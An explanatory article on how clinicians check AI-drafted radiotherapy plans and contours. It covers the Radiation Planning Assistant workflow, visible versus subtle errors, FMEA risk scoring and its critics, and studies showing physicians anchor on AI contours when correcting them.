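# How clinicians detect errors in AI-generated treatment plans, and what missed errors do to patients

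## How AI drafts a treatment plan and who checks it

Radiotherapy kills tumour cells with beams of radiation, and about half of all cancer patients receive it. Before the first session, a clinic produces a treatment plan: outlines of the tumour and the organs near it, a prescribed dose, the angles and shapes of the beams, and a calculation of how much radiation each part of the body will absorb. Until recently, people did most of this work at a computer, drawing the outlines by hand and adjusting the beams by trial and error. Machine-learning software now draws many of the outlines, and a few systems produce the whole plan. A clinician then checks the draft before treatment starts. This check is important because radiotherapy usually runs over many sessions, and a mistake in the plan repeats at every one.

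The Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed for clinics in low- and middle-income countries, is one of the systems that produce the whole plan. A clinic uploads a scan to a website, fills in a form and gets back contours (the outlines) and a plan. The FDA (2023), the American regulator of medical devices, cleared it for cancers of the head and neck, cervix and breast and for tumours that have spread to the brain. *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* (2026) reports that it has been in clinical use for over a year. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype version for prostate cancer in enough detail to follow a patient through it.

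### The scan and the form

For example, a man whose cancer has not spread beyond the prostate has a three-dimensional CT scan of his pelvis, lying in the position he will hold during treatment. A member of staff uploads the scan and completes a form that the RPA's developers call a service request. The form specifies the parts of the body to treat (the prostate alone, or also the seminal vesicles and pelvic lymph nodes), the prescription (the total dose and number of sessions), and the safety margins around the targets. Any clinical user can fill in the form, but someone with a radiation oncologist's rights in the system, normally the doctor in charge of the treatment, has to approve it.

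In conventional planning these decisions are spread over the course of the work, but with the RPA a person makes nearly all of them at the start, and the software applies them to every later step. The number fields accept only values within a permitted range, so they block a dose ten times too high but let through a wrong dose that is plausible. The protocol in Court and colleagues' study sets a dose of 60 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) to the prostate, but the form also accepted 66.

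*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023) identifies three points in the RPA's workflow where the user's check matters most: approving the service request, reviewing the CT scan, and reviewing the contours. After each check, the approved data go into the software and affect the plan.

### Contours and margins

The RPA draws contours with deep learning. Developers train a neural network on scans that clinicians have already outlined, until it can label each small block of a new scan as rectum, bladder, bone and so on. MD Anderson used 3,495 scans from 3,288 patients for the main normal tissues of the head and neck.

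Some contours mark organs at risk, the healthy tissue near the target whose dose the plan must limit. For the prostate patient, these include the rectum, the bladder, the bowel and the tops of the thigh bones. Other contours mark the target. The clinical target volume (CTV) is the visible tumour plus the tissue likely to hold microscopic disease, which in this case means the whole prostate. The software enlarges the CTV by a margin taken from the form to create the planning target volume (PTV). The margin is needed because the prostate shifts from day to day and nobody can position a patient perfectly. Under the protocol, it is 6 mm in every direction except towards the rectum at the back, where it is 4 mm.

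Target contours need more judgement than organ contours. The edge of a bladder is visible on the scan, whereas a clinical target volume (CTV) can include tissue that looks normal. Vorbach, Putz and colleagues (2025) surveyed radiotherapy staff in German-speaking countries for *Contouring in transition*. More than 90% of those with AI contouring used it for organs in the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. Only 22% said it saved them time in defining the CTV.

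Radiation oncologists are mainly responsible for checking the contours, though hospitals can delegate this to other trained staff. Under the UK Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), the reviewer checks every structure on every slice and in all three planes, starting with the targets and the organs closest to them. The guidance also warns against relying on the margin to compensate for a bad contour. Daily imaging on the treatment machine has let clinics shrink their margins, which leaves less room for error.

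In the cleared version of the RPA, the timing of this check depends on the plan's complexity. For complex plans, such as those for the head and neck, the user edits the contours before the software plans the beams. For simpler plans, the software finishes the plan first, and a user who then changes a contour in the RPA must also delete the plan.

### The dose, and how to read it

Once the contours and prescription are set, the software must find beams that deliver the dose to the PTV and spare the organs. The RPA plans treatments in which the machine rotates around the patient and reshapes the beam as it moves. A statistical model built from earlier patients' plans estimates how low the dose to each organ can go, given where this patient's organs lie. An optimiser then adjusts the beam settings until the computed dose comes close to those goals.

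A human planner using ordinary planning software would look at the result, change the goals and run the optimiser again, perhaps several times. The RPA's developers set the goals in advance, with values meant to suit most patients. The user cannot easily edit the resulting plan, so a clinician who rejects it has to delete it and make a new one from scratch by the clinic's usual method.

Reviewers judge the computed dose largely from a graph, the dose-volume histogram, which has one curve for each structure. The horizontal axis shows dose, and the vertical axis shows the percentage of the structure that receives at least that dose. The curve for the PTV should stay near 100% almost up to the prescribed dose and then drop steeply. The curve for the rectum should fall much sooner. In the prostate protocol, no more than half of the rectum may receive 40 gray or more, and no more than 3% may receive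 60 gray or more.

D98%, a single point on such a curve, is the dose that at least 98% of a structure receives. Suppose the computer divides the PTV into 100 equal cubes and calculates the dose in each. The two lowest doses are 55.1 and 56.8 gray, and the next lowest is 57.6. Ninety-eight cubes receive 57.6 gray or more, so D98% is 57.6 gray. The protocol requires a D98% of at least 57 gray, 95% of the prescription, so the plan passes even though two cubes receive less than that.

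A plan's dose figure is reliable only if the target is outlined correctly. Court and colleagues deliberately made some plans with a uniform 3 mm margin instead of the standard one. When measured on the planning target volumes (PTVs) the software had used, the median prostate D98%, the dose that at least 98% of the volume receives, was 59.0 gray and passed comfortably. When measured on the PTVs the protocol called for, it was only 56.2 gray and failed. These doses were computed for a test, and no patient received them.

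### Approval and the first treatment

Before the finished draft goes to the treatment machine, the clinic imports the contours and the plan into its own planning system, recalculates the dose there and starts its reviews.

The radiation oncologist decides whether the plan suits this patient, which means judging whether it treats the right tissue to the right dose and whether the benefit justifies the dose to the rectum and bladder. A medical physicist then checks the patient's details, the dose and the technical settings in the finished plan, a step called the physics plan review. The first checklist that Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) wrote for reviewing plans from the RPA, in *Development and validation of a checklist*, had 90 items, from the prescription and the beam geometry to the scheduling of tasks. Most of the physicists and trainees who took part in their tests still spent less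 than half an hour on each plan.

Radiation therapists, called therapeutic radiographers in Britain, come last. They position the patient, compare the plan on the treatment machine with the approved one, and deliver the dose. Many clinics also measure the beam with a detector panel on the machine, a technique called portal dosimetry.

These people do not all see the same information. Based on experience at their own hospital and on published work, Court and colleagues designed their study on the assumption that a physicist reviews the plan in the clinic's planning system and may never open the service request, where the margin was entered. If they are right, only the doctor who approves the form is certain to see the margin as a number, and that happens before the plan exists.

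### Why so much rests on the reviewer

Regulators have cleared these products to assist clinicians. The RPA's clearance states that it is "not intended to be used as a primary treatment planning system", and that users must import all its contours and plans into their own system for review, editing and final dose calculation. The FDA describes RayStation, a commercial planning system, as software that "proposes" treatment plans, which authorised users review and approve. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on new technology, accepted nine contouring products in 2023 on condition that a healthcare professional reviews the contours before use. Under the Royal College's guidance, whoever approves a contour is ultimately responsible for its use.

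The safety case for the RPA also assumes that reviewers check its output competently, but it doesn't establish how many errors they catch. To get the RPA cleared, MD Anderson had to show that it was substantially equivalent to a planning system already on the market. In its comparison, MD Anderson stated several times that users review and edit the output of both products before clinical use. The application included tests of the software on scans from several centres, but no clinical tests.

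In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025*, 81% of British cancer centres reported using AI to outline tumours or organs (contouring), and 35% used it to help check plans. AI planning is much less common than AI contouring. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 radiotherapy professionals and found that 68 used AI, 60 of them for contouring and 16 for treatment planning. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list and a professional meeting, so the true rates are probably lower.

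AI contouring is attractive because it can save time, and three quarters of the British centres with it said it had reduced their workload. But checking the contours also takes time, and the Royal College wants hospitals to set aside hours for it in doctors' job plans. Hospitals may find this hard because they are short of staff. Only 35% of the heads of service in the census thought they had enough clinical oncologists for safe and effective care, and only 15% thought they had enough other staff, including medical physicists and radiographers.

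### Plans written in words

Other treatment plans are written as text. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, can read a patient's history and draft a course of care that specifies the drugs, their order, and the tests and follow-up. Decision-support software does a related job, using data from the medical record to recommend, for example, a drug regimen. The clinician's task is broadly the same, which is to accept, change or reject the draft.

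Reviewing the text is quite different because there are few fixed numerical limits to check it against. A pharmacist can look up the maximum dose of a drug, but there is no equivalent of D98% for deciding whether a frail patient should have chemotherapy at all, and two good doctors may disagree about it. The reviewer has to work out from the patient's record and the relevant guideline what the plan should contain, including anything the draft left out. Omissions are easy to miss because everything the draft does say may be correct. Later evidence on LLM errors supports this more strongly for some tasks than for others.

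Some of these tools reach the clinic without the approval process that radiotherapy software goes through. Eight of the 68 AI users in Sohn and colleagues' survey had used consumer products such as ChatGPT for clinical documentation. Writing notes is much less consequential than choosing a treatment, but Sohn and colleagues saw enough risk in it to call for rules on where such tools should be used. In the same survey, eight users were unsure what part AI played in their clinical decisions, though this result is harder to interpret.

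### Measuring the check

To measure how well reviewers catch errors, researchers plant errors in plans and record what the reviewers flag. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of real errors that reviewers flag. Specificity is the share of correct items that they leave unflagged. Both measures are needed because a physicist who flagged every plan would have a perfect detection rate but a specificity of zero.

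Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or correct it too little. Good software may well encourage it. In *Implementation of intelligent All-in-one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy*, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reported that about 81% of the plans from another end-to-end system met clinical standards with no manual changes. A reviewer who accepted every plan would have been right about four times out of five.

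## What makes an error visible or subtle

Reviewers who mostly see good plans usually stop at a bad one because they notice a mismatch, such as a dose above its limit or an outline that misses the organ. An error is visible when it contradicts something in front of the reviewer, and subtle when the plan is internally consistent and the reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the plan with an outside reference.

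A reviewer can see that a plan for the prostate patient fails if 8% of the rectum receives 60 gray or more, because the protocol allows only 3%. The wrong 3 mm margin that Court and colleagues used in some of their plans is harder to notice, because the dose covers the PTV that the software drew and all the plan's numbers are consistent.

### Where the contradiction lies

A reviewer can see some errors in the plan itself, but must check the scan or the patient's record to see others, and still others require knowledge that none of these contains.

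A reviewer can detect the rectal overdose from the plan itself, using only the dose-volume histogram and the protocol's list of limits. This kind of check is mechanical enough for software to do, and the RPA already compares some beam settings with the values its developers expect.

A misplaced contour is visible against the scan. If the outline of the bladder strays into the rectum, the CT image shows that it doesn't match the organ, but the dose histogram may still look fine because the computer only adds up the dose inside the outline. Reviewers can still miss a visible error. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, researchers deleted ten slices from the outline of a cervical cancer target, leaving a gap that anyone scrolling through the scan could find. None of the physicists who took the final version of the test found it. They complained about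 confusing colours and the length of the document they had to check.

A plan for the wrong side of the body, an error Nealon and colleagues planted in some of their test plans, may have contours that fit the anatomy on that side and doses that meet every limit. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to check the patient's record to see which side the tumour is on. A wrong prescription can pass the same checks, and the reviewer also needs the record to catch it.

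A wrong margin doesn't contradict the scan, and it usually doesn't contradict the record either. To catch it, the reviewer has to know the clinic's rule and measure the gap between the CTV and the PTV. Missing steps are just as hard to detect. If nobody asked about radiotherapy the patient had years ago at another hospital, the new plan may keep the spinal cord under its limit for one course of treatment, but nothing on the screen shows the dose the cord has already absorbed. Omissions in plans written by language models pose the same difficulty.

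Who reviews the plan also affects whether an error is visible, because a physicist who never opens the service request sees the margin only as a gap between two outlines.

### Scoring errors before they happen

Radiotherapy departments try to anticipate errors with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that came from military and industrial engineering. A team maps every step of a process, lists the ways each step could fail and the possible causes, and gives each cause three scores from 1 to 10. Occurrence (O) is how often it happens, severity (S) is how much harm it would do if nobody caught it, and detectability (D) is how likely it is to go unnoticed. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN):

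RPN = O × S × D

The name "detectability" is misleading because a high score means the error is hard to detect. *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (Huq, Fraass and colleagues, 2016), from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, sets out the scales that radiotherapy mostly uses. A detectability score of 2 means that about 0.2% of such errors go unnoticed, a 5 means 2%, and a 7 means 10%. The worst score, 10, means only that more than 20% of them persist through the whole course of treatment.

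Scores of 5 to 8 on the severity scale cover errors that would raise the rate of relapse or injury enough to show up statistically in a large group of patients. Scores of 9 and 10 cover errors highly likely to cause serious harm to the individual patient. As a rough guide, Huq and colleagues put dose errors of 5–10% in the lower band and errors of 10–20% in the upper.

A later AAPM group, Task Group 275, used FMEA to decide what a physics plan review should cover. Its 2020 report, *Strategies for effective physics plan and chart review in radiation therapy*, identified the 112 highest-risk failures for the first review of a photon or electron plan. According to *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT*, the group also received survey replies from 1,526 physicists and proposed 151 items to check. Court and colleagues note that the high-risk failures include wrong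 prescriptions and wrong PTV margins, and that the group considered margins very hard for physicists to review.

### One visible error and one subtle error

Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) published scores for an automated planner in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*. They analysed an early version of the RPA that planned a simple four-beam treatment for cervical cancer. Three physicists and a radiation oncologist divided the process into 30 steps, and the physicists then found 68 ways the process could fail, with 113 causes.

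One visible error on their list is a scan of a patient lying in the wrong orientation, for example head first instead of feet first. Kisling and colleagues gave this an occurrence of 3, a severity of 9 and a detectability of 2:

3 × 9 × 2 = 54

The severity is high because the radiation could go to the wrong place. The detectability score is low because the scan shows the problem, and the RPA also automatically compares the scan with a whole-body reference image.

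Now suppose a doctor wants an unusual dose for a patient but forgets to change the default prescription on the form. This received an occurrence of 4, a severity of 9 and a detectability of 7:

4 × 9 × 7 = 252

The two errors are equally severe, and the subtle one happens only slightly more often, so most of the difference between them comes from how easy they are to detect. The default is the dose that most such patients receive, so a reviewer who compares the plan with normal practice finds nothing odd. Only someone who knows what the doctor intended for this patient can catch the error.

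In manual planning, staff may copy the prescription from one system to another, and a copying mistake leaves two documents that disagree. The RPA carries a single entry through every later step. Kisling and colleagues point out that this prevents many copying errors but depends on the first entry being right. If that entry is wrong, the later steps all match it, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

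The timing of an error can therefore matter as much as its type. One failure on the list is a software fault that puts the beams in the wrong position relative to the isocentre, the point on which they should converge. The fault has a detectability score of 2 and an RPN of 18 if it happens after the software has shaped the beams, but a score of 6 and an RPN of 54 if it happens before. This is probably because the software shapes the beams to suit the wrong position if the fault comes first, whereas a later fault leaves the beams with shapes that no longer fit the anatomy.

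Adding a second source can sometimes make a subtle error visible. The highest RPN in the analysis, 504, was for cases in which wires or other markers on the patient's skin caused the software to put the isocentre in the wrong place. The RPA now finds the isocentre by two independent methods and flags the plan if they disagree. Kisling and colleagues lowered the detectability score from 8 to 5 to reflect this and other checks, which reduced the RPN to 315. They based the lower score on their own estimate of how well the checks would work, not on a count of the errors caught.

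### Severity is a separate question

How hard an error is to see does not determine how harmful it is. The table gives an example of each combination of visibility and harm. Three come from Kisling and colleagues' analysis, and the wrong choice of lymph nodes comes from *Hazard testing*.

| | Easy to detect | Hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher severity | Patient scanned in the wrong orientation (S 9, D 2) | Default prescription left unchanged by mistake (S 9, D 7) |
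| Lower severity | Wrong lymph nodes selected on the form for a head and neck cancer (S 5, D 2) | Patient poorly positioned for the scan (S 4, D 7) |

Errors with lower severity scores can still harm patients, since a severity of 5 already implies some injury or an underdosed tumour. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a frequent and subtle error can outrank a much more severe one. For example, poor positioning for the scan has an RPN of 168, while changing the default prescription to a wrong value has a severity of 9 but an RPN of 162.

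Some errors become easier to notice as they become more harmful. A larger shortfall in the dose to the target, for example, is worse for the patient and more likely to be noticed. In a hypothetical case of this kind, Huq and colleagues gave medium-sized errors the highest RPN, because small errors did little harm and large ones were rare and usually caught. They had no data to test the idea, but the 66 gray that the RPA's prostate form allows illustrates it. That dose is a 10% overdose, which is the boundary between the lower and upper severity bands in Huq and colleagues' guide.

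### How far to trust the scores

Most of these numbers are informed guesses. Kisling and colleagues could count some software failures because they had run the RPA on about 500 scans, but most of the failures on their list never occurred in testing. The three physicists agreed on scores for how often those failures would occur, and for the severity and detectability of every failure.

Detectability seems harder to agree on than occurrence or severity. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres scored 63 possible failures and differed most over detectability, even after discussing it. Some of this disagreement is probably legitimate, because an error may be easier to catch in a clinic with better checks. Published analyses also start from different assumptions.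 Huq and colleagues scored errors as if no specific checks existed, whereas Kisling and colleagues assumed a clinic that already did physics plan reviews, so the same detectability score means different things in the two analyses.

Better guesses would not make it valid to multiply the scores. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that the scores are ordinal, which means that they rank errors without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so multiplying by it makes little sense. The method also produces many ties. Only 120 different RPNs are possible between 1 and 1000, and 24 different combinations of scores give an RPN of 72. In Rangel and colleagues' exercise, treating a patient with the wrong version of a plan and a collision between parts of the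 treatment machine both had an RPN of 72, although the wrong plan had a severity of 9 and the collision had a severity below 8.

The Task Group 100 scales avoid part of this objection because they attach percentages to occurrence and detectability. But the percentages rise much faster than the scores. Taken at face value, an occurrence of 4 and a detectability of 7 mean that the unchanged default prescription would occur in 0.1% of plans and go unnoticed in 10% of those, or one plan in 10,000. For the wrong orientation, the figures are 0.05% and 0.2%, or one plan in a million. The errors are equally severe, so the first carries 100 times the risk of the second, but its RPN is less than five times as high.

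The RPN can even rank two errors in the wrong order. With the RPA's extra checks in place, Kisling and colleagues gave a software error in finding the isocentre an RPN of 4 × 9 × 4 = 144. They gave 2 × 9 × 7 = 126 to one entry for wrong answers to the form's questions about whether the patient is suitable for automated planning. Both errors have a severity of 9. On the Task Group's percentages, the isocentre error would get through in one plan in 100,000 and the wrong answers in one in 50,000, so the subtler error ranks lower even though it would reach patients twice as often. These rates are only as good as the guesses behind them, but the formula reverses the order those guesses imply.

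Departments don't agree on a cut-off for high risk either. In *Failure mode and effects analysis*, Schuller, Burns and colleagues (2017) treated any failure with an RPN above 100 or a severity of 9 or 10 as high risk. Kisling and colleagues used an RPN of 200 or more for their higher-risk group.

### Comparing the scores with real errors

Shebl and colleagues also compared FMEA's predictions with three years of incident reports. Two hospital teams had used the method to analyse how their wards gave two antibiotics. Their scores did not correlate significantly with the reports. This is weak evidence against the method, because only 22 incidents were relevant and staff do not report everything that goes wrong. It is more telling that the teams, who had set out to list every possible failure, did not foresee nine of the 22 incidents. Seven of those nine were omitted doses.

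Planted errors test detectability more directly. The wrong choice of lymph nodes in the table has a detectability score of 2, which on the Task Group 100 scale means that only about one such error in 500 should go unnoticed. In *Hazard testing*, two of the first four residents (doctors training in radiation oncology) missed it. A miss rate of half at the step designed to catch the error is hard to reconcile with such a low score, though the score could still be right because it covers every check up to the end of treatment, and someone else might have caught the error later. The residents said that the form packed its information too tightly. After the developers changed the layout, five new residents all caught the planted errors, so the same mistake had become easier to see without any change to the plan.

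### What defenders of the method say

Defenders concede much of this. Kisling and colleagues call FMEA inherently subjective and say their results may not represent the RPA's true risk. They value it because it makes a team look for failures before patients are exposed to them and shows where to add checks, and they intend to revise the scores as evidence comes in. Shebl and colleagues criticize FMEA but also found it useful for helping a team understand its own process. They object to relying on the scores alone to set priorities.

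To partly address the ranking problem, Huq and colleagues advise departments to sort the list twice, once by RPN and once by severity. Their own group also marked every step whose severity was 8 or more, even if its RPN was low. This draws attention to both of the errors that the formula put in the wrong order, since each has a severity of 9. A subtle error with a severity of 6 would still need a high RPN to get attention.

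Data can replace some of the guesses. In *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy using automated plan check*, a hospital team took its occurrence scores from two years of its own incident records, but still had to judge severity and detectability. Incident records are a poor guide to detectability because they omit errors that nobody noticed.

Another option is to prioritize failures without multiplying their scores. Rangel and colleagues tried a table from the car industry that sorts failures into high, medium and low priority, giving most weight to severity and least to detectability. In their main analysis, it picked out seven failures, all among the 30 that the traditional method selected. They acknowledge that some agreement was likely because both methods used the same scores.

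There are good reasons to give detectability the least weight. Experts agree on this score least, and Rangel and colleagues argue that preventing an error generally works better than trying to catch it later. But an error then gains little priority from being hard to see. Prevention can also create subtle errors. A default value on a form saves the user from typing a wrong number, but the highest-scoring prescription error in the RPA's analysis was a default that somebody should have changed.

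## How physicians correct AI contours

FMEA's detectability score treats an error as either caught or missed. This doesn't fit contours well, because a physician can notice that a contour is wrong and move it in the right direction, but not far enough. Part of the error then goes into the plan, even though the physician reviewed and corrected the contour.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) measured how much contouring error remains after physicians correct the AI's work in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*. Their hospital in Essen, Germany, treats bladder cancer with online adaptive radiotherapy, in which staff rescan the patient at each session and adjust the contours and plan while the patient lies on the treatment table. The bladder changes shape so much that conventional treatment uses margins of more than 10 mm around the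 clinical target volume (CTV). A plan fitted to the day's anatomy can use a smaller margin, but the physician has to check the contour while the patient waits.

### Thirteen physicians and three starting contours

In this workflow, AI outlines the bladder and rectum, and a physician checks those outlines. The software then transfers the target from an earlier scan to the new one, instead of drawing it with a neural network, and stretches it to follow the change in the organs. This step, called deformable image registration, produced most of the target errors in the study.

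Guberina and colleagues used pairs of scans from the same treatment session, one taken before staff adapted the plan and one after. They transferred the CTV from the earlier scan to the later one by three methods. The first stretched the CTV to fit the outlines of the bladder and rectum, the second also used image brightness, and the third copied the CTV without changing its shape.

To score the corrections, the researchers needed to know the target's true edge. They looked for small patches of its surface near a landmark, such as the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate, where they could line up the two scans locally and copy the true edge across. After screening 213 treatment sessions, they chose ten, which contained 13 patches where the two stretching methods disagreed by more than 5 mm.

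Thirteen physicians were each due to correct all ten targets three times, once from each starting contour. This crossover design lets researchers compare the same physician's results from different starting points. The physicians worked in three sittings within three months, with up to 100 minutes for ten contours. They saw the earlier scan and its approved contour beside the later scan, and had to make the later contour match the same anatomy. They did not know which method had produced each starting contour.

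### What remained after correction

For each patch and each physician, Guberina and colleagues compared the corrected contours that had started from the two stretching methods, which gave 169 pairs. The contour that started out worse was still worse after correction in 151 pairs (89%), compared with the roughly half expected if the starting contour had no influence.

In 119 of the 169 pairs, the physicians changed the worse contour more, but they usually didn't change it enough.

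To put a number on the shortfall, Guberina and colleagues fitted a line relating each patch's distance from the true edge after correction to its distance before. The slope was 0.70:

remaining error ≈ 0.70 × original error

An edge that starts 10 mm out of place ends up about 7 mm out after correction. The slope is the fraction of the original error that remains, so a slope of 0 would mean that physicians removed all of it. Individual physicians' slopes ranged from 0.43 to 1.03, so the most effective would leave about 4 mm of a 10 mm error and the least effective would leave all of it. These are averages, and individual corrections typically differed from the prediction by about 2 mm in either direction.

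Experience helped a little. The slope was 0.13 lower among physicians with two to four years' contouring experience, and 0.12 lower among those with more than four, than among those with less than two. For a 10 mm error, either difference amounts to just over 1 mm.

Combining the physicians' contours didn't solve the problem either. When Guberina and colleagues merged the corrected contours into a statistical consensus, the slope was 0.62, not significantly different from 0.70. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a consensus, but these physicians had all started from the same contour and tended to stay close to it. A second reviewer who sees only the edited contour may be influenced in the same way.

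The effect extended beyond the patches chosen for the test. Over the rest of the target's surface, where there was no true edge for comparison, the two stretching methods typically differed by only 1.8 mm before correction. About 75% of that gap remained afterward.

### The dose to the tissue left out

A contour can miss part of the target without underdosing it, because the margin may still cover the missing tissue. Guberina and colleagues tested this by calculating the dose to the slivers of true target that lay outside the contour. They used the method that stretched the CTV to fit the organ outlines, which had performed worse than the other method in 11 of the 13 patches. They measured dose as the equivalent uniform dose, which reduces an uneven dose to a single figure and here gives most weight to the areas that received the least. The table shows how many slivers fell below 95% of the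 intended dose.

| Contour | Margin | Slivers underdosed |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 3 mm | 38% |
| Consensus after correction | 3 mm | 23% |
| Consensus after correction | 5 mm | 15% |
| Consensus after correction | 7 mm | 8% |

Correction helped, but the underdosed share fell below 10% only with a 7 mm margin. Guberina and colleagues conclude that the margin should include an allowance for errors that remain after review. This allowance would offset some of the margin reduction that makes adaptive treatment attractive.

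With 13 patches, 8% is a single patch. The slivers were small, typically 1.4% of the target, and most of the target was well covered. The researchers picked places where the algorithms disagreed, so these percentages don't measure how often bladder patients are underdosed. If the errors fall in different places from one session to the next, they will partly even out over a course of treatment. But the bladder tended to keep filling between the two scans, which could push the error in the same direction each time.

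All 13 physicians worked at one hospital. The bladder target is harder to correct than the outline of an organ because it may cover only part of the bladder wall and extend outside the bladder. The physicians always started from a ready-made contour, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better by drawing the target themselves.

### Editing compared with drawing by hand

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) compared contouring by hand with editing AI contours. Two oncologists in Iran, each with more than ten years' experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand on scans of 15 patients. Two months later, they edited contours from a commercial AI program for the same patients. They did each task twice, at least two weeks apart, and the researchers told them there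 were 30 patients so that they would not look for repeats.

The main measure was the Dice coefficient, which expresses how much two outlines overlap. For outlines A and B:

Dice = 2 × (volume shared by A and B) ÷ (volume of A + volume of B)

The Dice coefficient is 1 if the outlines are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If two doctors each outline 50 cubic centimetres and their outlines share 40, the coefficient is 2 × 40 ÷ 100 = 0.8.

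The two oncologists' contours agreed much more closely when they edited AI contours than when they drew by hand. The Dice coefficient between their contours rose from 0.78 to 0.89 for the prostate CTV and from 0.76 to 0.90 for the rectum. Each oncologist was also more consistent across repeated attempts when editing.

But two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If the software leaves out the lowest centimetre of the prostate and neither doctor notices, their edited contours will overlap almost perfectly even though both omit that tissue. Measuring accuracy requires a separate reference. In this study, a radiologist and two prostate oncologists drew the reference contours together. Arjmandi and colleagues added ten patients for this part and found the following Dice coefficients between each type of prostate CTV and the reference.

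| Prostate CTV | Oncologist A | Oncologist B |
|---|---|---|
| AI contour, unedited | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AI contour, edited | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Both oncologists improved the AI contour, but neither made it as accurate as their own manual contour. They closed about two thirds of the gap between the two. Results for the rectum were mixed. The bladder and the tops of the thigh bones have clearer edges, and their edited contours overlapped with the reference about as well as the manual ones or slightly better.

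This study is small, with two oncologists and one program, and manual contouring always came first. Its reference is also a human judgement, as the Royal College of Radiologists points out about manual contours in general. The Dice coefficient is a rough guide to whether a contour is fit for use. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, reviewers judged one outline of a partly collapsed lung a failure although its scores were good. Conversely, in small organs a slight error at the edge lowers the score a lot but takes little work to fix.

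### A smaller target that seemed better covered

Arjmandi and colleagues also calculated doses for nine patients per oncologist. They took a plan designed for the reference contours and measured how well it covered the PTVs made from the other contours. The prescription was 70 gray. The table shows the average D95%, the dose that at least 95% of the PTV receives.

| PTV made from | Oncologist A | Oncologist B |
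|---|---|---|
| Reference contour | 70 gray | 70 gray |
| Contour drawn by hand | 46 gray | 57 gray |
| Edited AI contour | 59 gray | 67 gray |

The edited contours appear better covered than the manual ones, although they overlapped less with the reference. On the dose maps, the researchers found that the edited contours were too small in the middle of the prostate, while the manual ones tended to be too large there. A contour that is too small fits more easily inside the high-dose region, and the prostate tissue it leaves out isn't counted in the coverage. The averages are also unstable. The 46 gray figure had a standard deviation of 38 gray, so a few patients probably account for much of the shortfall.

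The edited contours also made the dose to the rectum look higher. For oncologist A, the share of the rectum receiving 65 gray or more was 13% on the reference contour and 21% on the edited one, because the edited contour included slightly more of the rectum.

The researchers then made a new plan for each set of contours. All the plans met the hospital's limits, and target coverage did not differ significantly between them. This shows that a planner can produce an acceptable plan from any of the contours. It is weaker evidence that the contours were good enough, because the researchers appear to have measured each plan's coverage on the contours it was made for. The plans with the wrong 3 mm margin in Court and colleagues' study passed for the same reason.

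### Bias or a deliberate choice

Automation bias is one explanation for these results. Another is anchoring bias, which the Royal College describes as the undue influence of the first interpretation a person sees. Anchoring may describe the Essen result better, since the physicians corrected the contours but stayed too close to the starting ones. Anchoring can also affect physicians who don't trust AI.

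Arjmandi and colleagues offer the more charitable explanation that a busy oncologist may see that an outline is a little off, judge that the difference won't affect treatment, and deliberately leave it. The Royal College advises clinicians to edit a contour only if the change will affect the plan. This advice works only if they can tell when it will. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest interviewing clinicians after they contour to find out which errors they overlooked and which they chose to leave.

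Deliberate tolerance of small errors probably explains some of the results from Iran, but it explains the Essen results less well. A physician who tolerated errors of 2 or 3 mm would leave small errors alone and correct large ones to within that limit. According to the fitted line, physicians instead left a similar proportion of each error uncorrected, whether it was large or small, including about 7 mm of a 10 mm error. They may have been unable to see the edge of the target clearly and compromised between their own estimate and the contour already on the screen, which would be reasonable if the contour were usually right.

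### When the AI contour is a good one

The strongest evidence that AI assistance improves contours is a randomised study of 97 radiation oncologists in low- and middle-income countries. In *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy*, Rasmussen, Akbarov and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned the oncologists' 23 institutions to two groups. One group outlined eight healthy organs in the head and neck by hand, and the other edited AI contours of the same organs. Three experts who had not seen the AI contours supplied the reference contours.

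The group with AI drew contours closer to the experts' for five of the eight organs. Its median Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap, was higher by 0.10 for the mouth cavity, 0.07 for the parotid (a salivary gland), 0.05 for the optic nerve, 0.04 for the spinal cord and 0.02 for the lower jaw. AI also saved time on five organs, including more than six minutes on the jaw. A teaching session on contouring guidelines improved accuracy for only two organs.

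AI assistance also prevented most gross errors. Rasmussen and colleagues counted a contour as an outlier if its Dice coefficient was below 0.4. Outliers made up 2.5% of the manual contours and 0.2% of the AI-assisted ones. Five of the manual contours missed the organ completely. At that rate, one organ would be missed for every 18 patients.

These results are compatible with the less favourable ones from Iran. Rasmussen and colleagues supplied AI contours that agreed closely with the experts' reference, whereas the AI prostate contours in Iran were worse than those the oncologists could draw unaided. If reviewers stay close to the contour they are given, whether it improves or worsens their work will depend on how good it is.

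Participants accepted 24% of the AI contours unchanged, and about two thirds of the oncologists did this at least once. Only 30% of the unchanged contours were closer to the reference than their group's average for that case, which suggests that editing usually helped. The participants did the exercise on top of their clinical duties, with no patient's treatment at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

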